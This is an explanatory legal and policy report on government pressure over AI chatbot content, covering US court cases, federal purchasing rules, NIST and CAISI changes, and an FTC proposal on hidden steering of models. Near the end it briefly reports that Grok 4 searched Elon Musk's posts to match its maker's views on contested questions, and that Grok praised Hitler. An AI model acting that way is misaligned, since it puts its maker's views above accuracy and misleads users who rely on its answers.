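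Most of the plaintiffs could not show that officials had contacted the platform that restricted them, about the same topic, before the restriction. Three doctors were restricted in 2020, before the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began discussions with the platforms concerned. One complained about LinkedIn, but there was no evidence that White House officials had ever contacted it. Facebook had announced stricter rules on Covid misinformation before White House officials began talking to it. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the best evidence, but Facebook had begun limiting her pages before most of the communications she blamed. By the time she sued in 2022, officials' contacts with the platforms had also become much less frequent.

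The Court accepted that officials had influenced some of the platforms' decisions, but it also found that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgement. It expressed no view on the lower court's test for when government pressure turns a private decision into a government one. The ruling therefore proves neither the Democrats' claim that the officials acted lawfully nor the Republicans' claim that they engaged in censorship.

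A conservative chatbot user would have even more trouble establishing standing. Hines knew which of her pages Facebook had limited and when. A chatbot user would have to show that an official pressed the developer about a subject, that the model then began refusing requests on it, and that the company would not have made the change anyway. The user could claim a right to hear what the model would have said, but the Court rejected a similar claim because the plaintiffs had no specific connection to the speakers they wanted to hear. Someone who wanted help writing their own post might do better, since the refusal affects their own speech. The developer would have the simplest case, because it would know who had threatened it.

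The case continued in the lower court until the Trump administration settled it. By then, two of the original plaintiffs had left the suit to take jobs in the health agencies they were suing. The parties signed a consent decree in *Missouri v. Biden*, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, in March 2026. The decree bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the cybersecurity agency CISA from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them suppress protected speech, and from dictating or vetoing moderation decisions. Judge Terry Doughty approved the decree, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*.

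The decree is much narrower than its supporters suggest. It lasts ten years, applies to five platforms (Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube) and protects only the plaintiffs' posts. It does not mention chatbots. If an agency breaks it, the court can order officials to withdraw a statement but cannot fine them. The parties agreed that the settlement was not an admission about the facts or the law, though Senator Eric Schmitt, who brought the suit as Missouri's attorney general, announced that it "concludes" that the government censored Americans (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case*, 2026).

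### The same test for Republicans

Two Trump administration officials have since lost an early ruling in a similar case. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group where people in Chicago reported sightings of immigration agents. Another plaintiff made Eyes Up, an app for preserving and viewing videos of the agents' activity. After Facebook disabled the group and Apple removed the app from its store, the plaintiffs sued Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, and Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security.

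On April 17, 2026, Judge Jorge Alonso ruled that the plaintiffs were likely to win. He found that officials had demanded the removals and hinted that Facebook and Apple could face prosecution if they refused, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. He issued an injunction in May and refused to dismiss the case in August. The parties were still gathering evidence in October, so the court had not yet issued a final judgment.

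Bondi made causation easier to prove by announcing online that Facebook removed the group after her department contacted it. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* had no such direct evidence. In *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy*, Calvert (2026) argued that Bondi and Noem will have practised the kind of jawboning Trump condemned when he took office if the ruling becomes permanent. The case also gives Democrats a reason to want the strict rule against coercion that conservatives have long asked for.

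### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

These cases were about things people had written or made. A chatbot's answer has no human author in the usual sense, and courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects it.

The best precedent for AI companies is *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), in which the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed Texas and Florida laws against removing political speech from social media. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority explained why Texas would probably lose over the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. It reasoned that a platform that removes, labels or demotes posts under its own rules is making editorial choices, much as a newspaper does with its opinion page. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives, but the Court held that a state may not change private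 speech to achieve a better ideological balance.

By the same reasoning, a developer makes an editorial choice when it instructs its raters to mark down racist jokes or decides that its chatbot should be blunt about immigration. If courts agree, laws requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral or to avoid "harmful bias" would be very hard to defend in court.

The comparison is imperfect because a platform selects posts that people have written, while a language model produces new sentences that nobody at the company has read. The Court also left open the case of a feed that gives users what their behaviour suggests they want, without applying any standards of its own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, separately questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves an AI moderation tool to determine what is hateful.

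Deliberate post-training is probably the company's best answer to that doubt. The more carefully a developer writes a policy and trains the model to follow it, the easier it is to call the model's answers the company's own expression. This is a problem for the critics, because "woke" answers that a company deliberately trained its chatbot to give might have more constitutional protection than a slant the model absorbed by accident.

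In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of a role-playing chatbot after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech, although she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her ruling.

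That same week in 2025, a Georgia court treated ChatGPT's output more like ordinary publication. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued OpenAI for defamation after the chatbot falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI under the usual defamation rules, including the constitutional rule that a public figure must prove the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. The judge did not need to decide whether a chatbot's words are speech in every context.

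Companies and users have stronger rights when a person uses AI to express a political message. In 2024 California passed two laws against deceptive election deepfakes, after Elon Musk shared a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. One law let people sue over certain deceptive election content, and the other required large platforms to block or label it. Christopher Kohls, who made the parody, challenged both laws, and Judge John Mendez struck them down in August 2025. He held that the law allowing lawsuits violated the First Amendment and that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what users post.

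Mendez had earlier criticized the label that the first law required on satire, which would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video. His rulings make broad bans on political deepfakes difficult, even when the deepfakes are misleading, but they leave more room for narrow rules, such as ones against fake notices about when to vote. They give much less guidance on what a chatbot writes in answer to a question, because Kohls had chosen his message himself.

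A newer case in Minnesota has clarified little so far. The state banned "nudification" technology, which alters pictures of people to realistically show intimate parts that the originals did not, and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. Musk's xAI challenged the ban as a restriction on speech. On September 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question, and the company has appealed. Even if Minnesota wins, the ruling might rest on the harm that sexual images do to the people in them, and that reasoning would not help a state that wanted to regulate political answers.

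If courts hold that a chatbot's output is not speech, that would also hurt the critics, because a company could no longer argue that officials had suppressed its expression by making it change the chatbot's answers. Users might still claim that the government had interfered with what they could read, but that is a difficult claim after *Murthy*.

### Compelled disclosure

A government that requires a company to report test results makes the company speak, though it does not directly suppress anything. The Supreme Court generally lets the government require companies to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their products if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Courts apply stricter review when a company has to express an opinion on a disputed subject.

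A California law in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data used to train their models, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and forced it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that requirements to disclose ordinary facts about how a company builds a model can survive a legal challenge.

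An earlier California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. Musk's X Corp. challenged it, and in September 2024 the federal appeals court for the western states held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take positions on contested political questions. The state later agreed not to enforce them.

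A rule that made AI companies publish their "bias" and "disinformation" scores would fall somewhere between the two laws. The number of harmful requests a model refused is a fact, but the company has to decide which requests are harmful before it can count them. If the government wrote the definitions, the company would be reporting its results in the government's political terms. Reporting whether a model helps a novice make a weapon raises this problem far less, though companies could still object to revealing trade secrets.

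### From private tests to official threats

The government's part in a test can range from nothing to an open threat, and the legal risk rises accordingly.

Suppose a company tests its chatbot without any government involvement, decides that arguments against mail voting count as disinformation, and trains the model to refuse to make them. The company has suppressed a lawful opinion in its own product, but under *Moody* it probably has a constitutional right to do so. The First Amendment gives its customers no claim against the company. They can complain or switch to a competitor, and they may have a claim under consumer protection law if the company advertised the chatbot as neutral.

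A company might instead act on voluntary guidance, such as NIST's AI 600-1. The government is allowed to express opinions and publish recommendations, and it does not have to be neutral when it speaks for itself. Critics can point out that Vullo's letters were also "guidance" on "risk management", and that the Rhode Island commission, like NIST, had no power to punish anyone. But the commission brought in the police, and Vullo had allegedly offered Lloyd's a deal, whereas NIST offered its suggestions to any organisation and attached no penalty. A court would probably see AI 600-1 differently if the Justice Department had privately told Google that following it would end an antitrust case.

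The critics' best legal argument against voluntary guidance relies on government encouragement rather than threats. In the social media case, the appeals court held that the government is responsible for a private decision that it "significantly encourages," which the court defined as exercising active, meaningful control over the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether this test was correct. Even under this generous test, a published document gives officials no control over what a company does with it. The AI Safety Institute's early access to models would be a closer case, but a company that could reject the institute's suggestions would still control its own decisions.

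Compulsory reporting is harder to judge because its legality depends on what companies must report. The Biden administration's requirement that companies report tests for biological weapons and hacking would probably have survived a First Amendment challenge, since the government has a strong interest in security and was not asking for opinions. A duty to report how well a chatbot avoided disinformation would have been much more vulnerable. If the government made companies pass a political bias test before releasing a chatbot, it would be deciding in advance which answers the public could read. The U.S. Supreme Court condemned Rhode Island's lists of objectionable books partly because they restrained publications in advance without notice, a hearing or review by a judge.

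Bias tests for hiring software are easier to defend legally. A law that forbids employers to reject applicants because of their race regulates a decision, even if the employer relies on a score that a language model produces in words. The state can demand evidence about that decision without controlling what the model writes about race for anyone else.

Preston Byrne, a lawyer who represents clients against internet regulators abroad, thinks compulsory evaluation of AI would be dangerous even when its stated purpose is safety. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, Byrne (2026) notes that Dario Amodei compares his proposed evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and that Amodei ultimately wants regulation to cover companies that refuse to cooperate. Byrne replies that the Constitution protects speech but not accounting fraud, and that American law generally protects software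 development too. He expects state-backed evaluators to repeat what he regards as the censorship of social media.

He is right that calling someone a safety evaluator does not remove the constitutional problem. But the government can regulate what software does as well as what it expresses, and a test of whether a model can break into a hospital's network concerns what it does. His argument would be much stronger against an evaluator who graded a model's political answers, or an agency that used its security-testing access to complain about those answers.

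The easiest case is an official who threatens a company over particular answers. If a federal official told OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from criticising the president or face an investigation, that would almost certainly be unconstitutional under *Vullo*, whether or not OpenAI gave in. Andrew Bailey's 2025 letters about how chatbots ranked Trump came close to this. Officials may enforce real advertising laws against AI companies, but the Court held that the NRA's admitted violations of insurance law did not excuse Vullo if she used them to punish its advocacy. A court would therefore have to decide whether Bailey was trying to enforce advertising law or to punish the companies for their chatbots' answers.

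The law therefore leaves out much of what worries the critics, including companies' general fear of agencies that might one day regulate them. If that fear were enough to establish censorship, NIST could not publish advice on bias, and a Republican agency could not advise developers to protect free speech. Courts look for an explicit or implied threat that a reasonable company would connect with its speech, and the public record contains little sign that Biden's officials made such a threat to chatbot makers.

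The Trump administration accepted a similar limit when it settled *Missouri v. Biden*. Under the settlement, the agencies may still give platforms information to use as they wish, and may call a post wrong or contrary to the administration's views, as long as they do not threaten punishment.

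## What did the critics change in federal standards and purchasing once in office?

The critics withdrew some of the federal requests to test for unfair treatment of minorities and for misinformation, and ordered the removal of others. But they still try to influence what chatbots say. President Trump now requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral, so the government is again asking companies about false output and bias. The new rules are mandatory, but only for companies that sell to the government, while Biden's guidance on the same subjects was voluntary.

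### Changes at NIST

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed a replacement that called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". NIST's AI Safety Institute soon revised the cooperative agreement signed by members of its consortium, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that helped it develop tests. Wired reported in March 2025 that the institute had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from members, and had asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias". The new agreement also dropped language encouraging work on models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth, and on ways to trace and label synthetic content.

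The term "ideological bias" is no clearer than the terms it replaced. NIST had at least given examples of harmful bias, such as image generators that show too few female doctors, but a researcher told to reduce ideological bias has to guess whose ideology counts as bias.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would keep making voluntary agreements with companies and focus on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign systems for security flaws and "malign foreign influence". This changed less for American models than Lutnick implied, because the institute's published tests had already covered biology, hacking and software.

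According to NIST, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework. In August 2026, NIST still described the revision as in progress, and it doesn't seem to have released a new version since. Meanwhile, its web page *AI Risk Management Framework* announced a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure in April 2026, and in June the page still listed AI 600-1, the guide with the detailed advice on bias and false content.

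The revision may be modest. One of the framework's categories concerns diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks, and NIST would presumably delete or rewrite it. But the instruction does not mention "harmful bias", so NIST could follow it fully and still advise companies to measure whether their systems treat groups unfairly. A company that found the old advice useful can keep using it.

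### The order on "woke AI"

Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on the same day. In the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), he told agencies to buy only language models developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
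- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The first principle covers much of what NIST had recommended under "information integrity", such as comparing a model's output with known facts. The second prohibits bias, but it protects political neutrality rather than the groups NIST meant to protect.

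Trump's examples of failure include a model, evidently Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Another model supposedly said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. A neutral test would catch these errors. But every dogma he names belongs to the left, and his definition of DEI extends beyond such errors to the "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. A chatbot that explained the evidence for unconscious bias, along with the criticisms of it, would arguably be incorporating the concept.

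The order also requires new contracts to let an agency charge the vendor for the cost of removing a model. The agency can do this if it ends the contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable time.

### What vendors have to document

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 120 days to turn the principles into instructions. It issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. The memorandum restates both principles but omits the words "such as DEI". That makes the rule look more neutral, though a memorandum can't amend an executive order.

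Agencies must ask any company offering a language model for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which says what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a summary of the model, the wider system or its data, usually covering training, known risks and test scores;
- tutorials or guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Large developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the chatbot, can also ask about training, standing instructions, and the kinds of output that filters block. It can ask how the vendor tested for bias and what the results were. OMB gives the example of paired prompts on political topics, a method Anthropic has used to measure even-handedness. OMB also suggests asking whether the vendor uses red-teaming "to protect against incidents of bias in generated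 output". In 2024 Steve DelBianco warned that officials would look for bias in companies' red-team results. OMB, now under a Republican administration, tells agencies they may ask for something very similar.

An agency can also ask whether the vendor changed its model to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one. That includes U.S. states as well as the European Union, and the administration has been fighting state AI laws separately.

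OMB places few limits on what agencies may demand from vendors. Agencies should avoid requiring a vendor to disclose sensitive technical data, such as model weights, "where practicable", so an agency with a strong enough reason could still ask for it. Requests for extra information should concern actions directly relevant to the principles.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. They must also give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. Such reporting is closer to the social media disputes, in which officials complained about specific posts, than anything in NIST's guidance is. A federal employee who dislikes what a chatbot writes about climate change can now complain about that answer through an official channel, and the vendor could lose its contract.

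The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it there too. It also exempts models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence, provided the agencies check the models first, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own paperwork. It doesn't govern the general testing methods that bodies such as NIST develop, including methods for red-teaming. OMB recognises that neutrality matters less in some products, such as a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

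### The contract clauses

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many other agencies, turned the principles into contract language. In March it released a first draft of a clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for comment. Most of the clause is about protecting government data, but the part on neutrality changed with each version. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, compares the first two versions, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the last.

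| Version | What the contractor must do | Ideological content |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | No manipulation in favour of dogmas, with DEI as the example |
| June 2026 | Ensure that it follows them | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogma" in general |
| Final | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively | No ban on building in ideological judgments, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

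Companies had objected strongly to the June draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, wrote that contractors running other companies' models "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which builds software that runs other developers' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything such a model does and asked GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). These objections are fair because, while a developer can change how it trains its model, a reseller often knows little more about that training than the customer does.

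GSA conceded much of the wording but kept considerable power over vendors. It can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and can suspend a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report any material change that significantly increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. GSA also capped what a vendor would owe for removing a model at 25% of the affected order, according to Will. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* by the law firm Wiley.

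By contrast, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy told buyers in an October 20 memo that compliance with the principles was mandatory and gave them template contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Buyers can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase. A company could therefore find the "Unbiased AI Principles" named in its Pentagon contract but only a much vaguer duty in its GSA contract.

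No agency seems to have publicly cancelled a contract for breaking the principles. Grok was an early test of whether the administration would apply them even-handedly. In August 2025, a month after Grok praised Hitler on X, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked OMB to keep it out of government, arguing that it failed Trump's own standard. In September, GSA announced a deal to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents each. The deal broke no rule, because the new contract terms depended on guidance OMB had not yet issued. But an administration worried about ideological bias in general would have had good reason to wait.

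### Is this control of viewpoint?

The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Brookings Institution and the libertarian Cato Institute have all objected that the order is itself government control of viewpoint. The EFF worries that developers will reshape their models to suit the administration, and that discouraging work to reduce bias will make the models less accurate. Matthew Mittelsteadt of Cato argued that objectivity is hard to define and that nobody has yet found a reliable technical way to remove perceived bias. He added that foreign customers won't want models shaped by the US government's preferences.

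The critics' own five premises support this objection at least as well as they supported the objection to Biden's guidance. The government is asking about bias and falsehood. "Ideological dogma" is vague, and political appointees will help decide what it means. A vendor has a definite penalty to fear, because an agency can end its contract. The vendor's safest response is to tune the model away from anything an official might report, including lawful speech such as an argument that systemic racism exists.

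Trump's main defence in the order is that officials should be slow to regulate how privately sold models work, but have a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Every customer chooses what to buy, so an agency that needs a chatbot for questions about veterans' benefits can reasonably refuse one that lectures veterans about politics. A company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. Biden's guidance, by contrast, was addressed to anyone who built or used AI.

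The Supreme Court generally lets the government decide what it will pay for, but in 2013 it struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. That rule dictated what the groups professed as organisations, which went beyond the work the government was funding. By analogy, an agency could probably require neutral answers from the chatbot it buys, but could not require the company to make its public chatbot neutral too.

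Trump's order may not stay on the permitted side of that line. It refers to how developers build a model, and a company usually sells the same model to everybody. If neutrality requires different post-training, a vendor must either pay for a separate federal version or change the product for all its users. If changing the standing instructions is enough, the vendor can do so for federal customers alone at almost no cost. A few sentences of instructions markedly changed Grok's answers, so the cheaper option may often work.

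The money at stake is also hard to judge. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to agencies for a dollar, so giving up that income would have cost them almost nothing. But they presumably expected larger contracts later, and the Pentagon had just awarded four AI companies agreements worth up to $200 million each.

Another defence is that vendors can comply through disclosure. Trump told OMB to let them meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results. On a literal reading, a company could instruct its chatbot to take a progressive view of immigration, as long as users could easily find the instruction. Read this way, the rule would be much less like censorship, because it would expose a slant without forbidding it, and it would let conservatives see how a company had tuned its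 model.

But Trump let companies use disclosure to comply only with the part of the neutrality principle about judgments that developers build in. A model must still not "manipulate responses" in favour of a dogma, and the agency must still consider it truthful. A company that published its instructions in full could lose a contract because an official thought its model's answers about climate change were wrong.

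OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests for political bias within four months of the order. If the order prompted them, it produced useful information about a fault that conservatives had complained of for years. But the timing alone can't prove that it did, because both companies sell to conservatives and had commercial reasons to reassure them. Timing alone can't prove that Biden's officials caused Gemini's images of Black Vikings either.

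### Vendors that assess themselves

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, makes almost the opposite complaint, that vendors assess themselves. Under OMB's minimum requirements, a company does write its own policy, summarise its own model and report scores from tests that it may have designed. An agency that reads only those documents will get the company's own view of its model. The scores could depend on the choice of judge or topics, and a vendor has an incentive to choose the ones that make its model look good.

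As a partial remedy, OMB says agencies should treat the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which supports ending the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A contractor that knowingly lies about a material term can also face a fraud claim, though this deters false statements more than selective ones.

GSA's right to run its own tests is a better answer to Hickok than vendor self-testing, because it gives the government results that don't depend on the vendor's word. But it is a worse answer to the EFF, because officials who run the tests also decide what counts as "unsolicited ideological content", which makes it easier for them to impose their politics on the results. Independent evaluators working from published questions would ease both problems, provided that every vendor got the same questions and officials could not rewrite them after seeing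 the answers.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

The Action Plan that told NIST to stop referring to misinformation also told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model weights anyone can download. Much of the evaluation covered performance, cost and security, but CAISI also asked the models politically sensitive questions. It reported that the DeepSeek models echoed "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives four times as often as the American models in the comparison.

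This was a government test for disinformation. CAISI had to decide which narratives were false or misleading, then score a chatbot's answers against that judgement. Some of the decisions would be easy, since nobody outside Beijing's influence seriously doubts that Chinese troops killed protesters in 1989. The status of Taiwan would be harder, because it is a political and legal dispute on which American policy is deliberately ambiguous.

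If testing for disinformation is censorship, this evaluation should count as censorship too. The answers CAISI objected to are lawful in the United States. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. DeepSeek may not care what CAISI thinks, but American companies that build products on its models have customers and regulators at home who may. The American models also repeated some of the narratives, so the results gave their developers a reason to retune them.

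Supporters of the evaluation can reasonably reply that Chinese rules require chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so CAISI was largely measuring the effects of another government's censorship. Exposing those effects can lead to more speech. Months before the evaluation, Perplexity, an American AI company, released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. CAISI published its findings without punishing anyone, and left companies and users to decide what to do about them.

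Most of that reply also applies to Biden's guidance. NIST punished nobody by publishing AI 600-1, which companies were free to ignore. The DeepSeek case does differ in that Beijing imposes its rules by law, but that explains why a model gives false answers, not whether officials may identify them. The Trump administration has been inconsistent, because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the ratings company NewsGuard in the same year that CAISI rated the accuracy of chatbots. A critic could consistently accept CAISI's evaluation and object only to evaluations that officials back with threats, but would then have to drop most of the complaint about NIST.

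### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The broadest use of the word "woke" came in a dispute that had little to do with what chatbots say about politics. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, promised that military AI would not be "woke" and ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion, reports that he gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept such a term and that the company refused. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told agencies to stop using its products. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that could endanger government systems.

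Neither restriction concerned race, sex or diversity. Many people think a contractor should not limit how the military uses its software, but one can hold that view without regarding the limits as ideological bias. Conservatives had warned that officials would stretch "misinformation" to cover whatever they disliked, and their own officials were now stretching "woke" in the same way.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, permanently barred the administration from enforcing measures meant to cut Anthropic off from the government. She ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance"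 in criticising them and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its model. The EFF, which had opposed Trump's order on woke AI, reported the decision in Guariglia's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026).

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about its exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law. The majority held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and rejected the free speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that practices "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product is not the kind of risk the law covers. Lin's ruling on the parallel measures remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply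 chain risk* (2026).

The appeals court let the Pentagon refuse a product because of terms the seller had stated openly, which strengthens the argument that the government may choose what to buy. Lin's decision limits that argument, because a government that cuts off a company to punish it for criticism is no longer acting as an ordinary customer. The same distinction would apply under the Unbiased AI Principles if an agency dropped a chatbot for criticising the president but cited a lack of neutrality.

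## Can hidden political steering of a chatbot be treated as consumer fraud?

Hidden political steering can be consumer fraud when a company makes a definite promise about how its chatbot works and secretly breaks it. If a developer advertised its chatbot as politically neutral while telling its raters to mark down conservative arguments, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could probably sue under existing law. In July 2026 the commission proposed a much broader theory, arguing that AI companies in general have promised accuracy, so a company that secretly pursues some other aim is likely to deceive its users. The theory depends on what users expect, but the commission has offered little evidence of those expectations.

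The purchasing rules bind only companies that sell to the government. The FTC's proposal would apply to any company that markets AI to Americans.

### The order and the proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, mainly to stop states from regulating AI. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and two advisers to draft federal legislation that would override such laws. He also directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) points out that this left the commission no discretion to decide whether federal law overrides those state laws at all.

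The FTC released its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* on July 1, 2026. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The commission reasons that because companies market their systems as giving the best answer the technology allows, users expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise. In its view, a company that "steers" its model, adjusting the output toward an aim the user did not ask for, is likely to deceive users if it keeps that aim secret.

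According to the law firm Steptoe, the commission considers it irrelevant whether a developer steers its model because of its own politics, public pressure or a state law. The commission does not object to hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits.

The theory has some appeal. If a developer secretly trained a chatbot to favour a lender that paid for it, even when users asked for the cheapest mortgage, few people would mind the FTC calling that deception. A secret political aim is just as hard for users to detect. The commission also would not forbid left-wing or right-wing chatbots. The law firm BCLP (2026) reads the proposal as a demand for disclosure more than a ban.

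Bilal Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office during most of Trump's first term, supports part of the proposal. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he agrees that a good motive does not excuse deception and that a company cannot correct a misleading impression with fine print. But he thinks the commission has skipped most of what it normally has to prove.

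### The three elements of deception

Under a policy the commission adopted in 1983, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

These elements are easy to apply to a specific claim. In 2025 the commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said independent testing had found it to be 53% accurate.

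For the first element, the new proposal relies on slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". Sayyed replies that the 1983 policy treats such boasts as puffery, which ordinary customers do not take literally. When an advertisement only implies a claim, the commission often needs evidence of how customers understood it, such as a survey. He wants that evidence for each company.

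The companies do not all promise the same thing, either. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), a submission by three digital rights groups, contrasts two advertisements that the commission treats as equivalent. Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure", while xAI calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers".

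Grok's slogan is the closest to a promise of accuracy, and Grok would be a good test of whether the commission applies its theory evenly. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering contested questions. If xAI had secretly designed it to do that, the case would fit the commission's theory well. xAI said it had not, and that the behavior came from the model's own reasoning that it should match its maker's views.

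The second element is harder for the commission to prove. Its main evidence is an Anthropic finding that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. As Sayyed notes, this shows that people rely on chatbots, but not what they think developers trained chatbots to do. Someone might accept an answer while assuming that the developer had balanced accuracy against safety, tone and the law. The commission concedes that AI systems probably pursue several objectives and that users will often expect this. It also admits in a footnote that the line around bias "may be difficult to draw".

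In Sean Westwood's study, both Democrats and Republicans noticed that chatbots' answers leaned left. Many users may therefore already expect some slant, and it is hard to deceive people about something they have noticed. But someone who reads a single answer about rent control, with nothing to compare it with, could easily miss the slant.

Materiality is probably the easiest element to establish. A conservative who learned that a developer had trained its chatbot to favour liberal arguments might well switch to another. Sayyed accepts that consumers may care about this, but objects that the commission presumes they do across the whole industry. The 1983 policy allows that presumption for express claims and for claims about central matters such as performance or safety, and calls for "special caution" with other implied claims.

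He adds that the commission is supposed to look closely before acting against cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, which describes many chatbots. This argument is weaker for hidden steering, because users can't tell whether a model has softened an argument the way they can tell whether a recipe worked.

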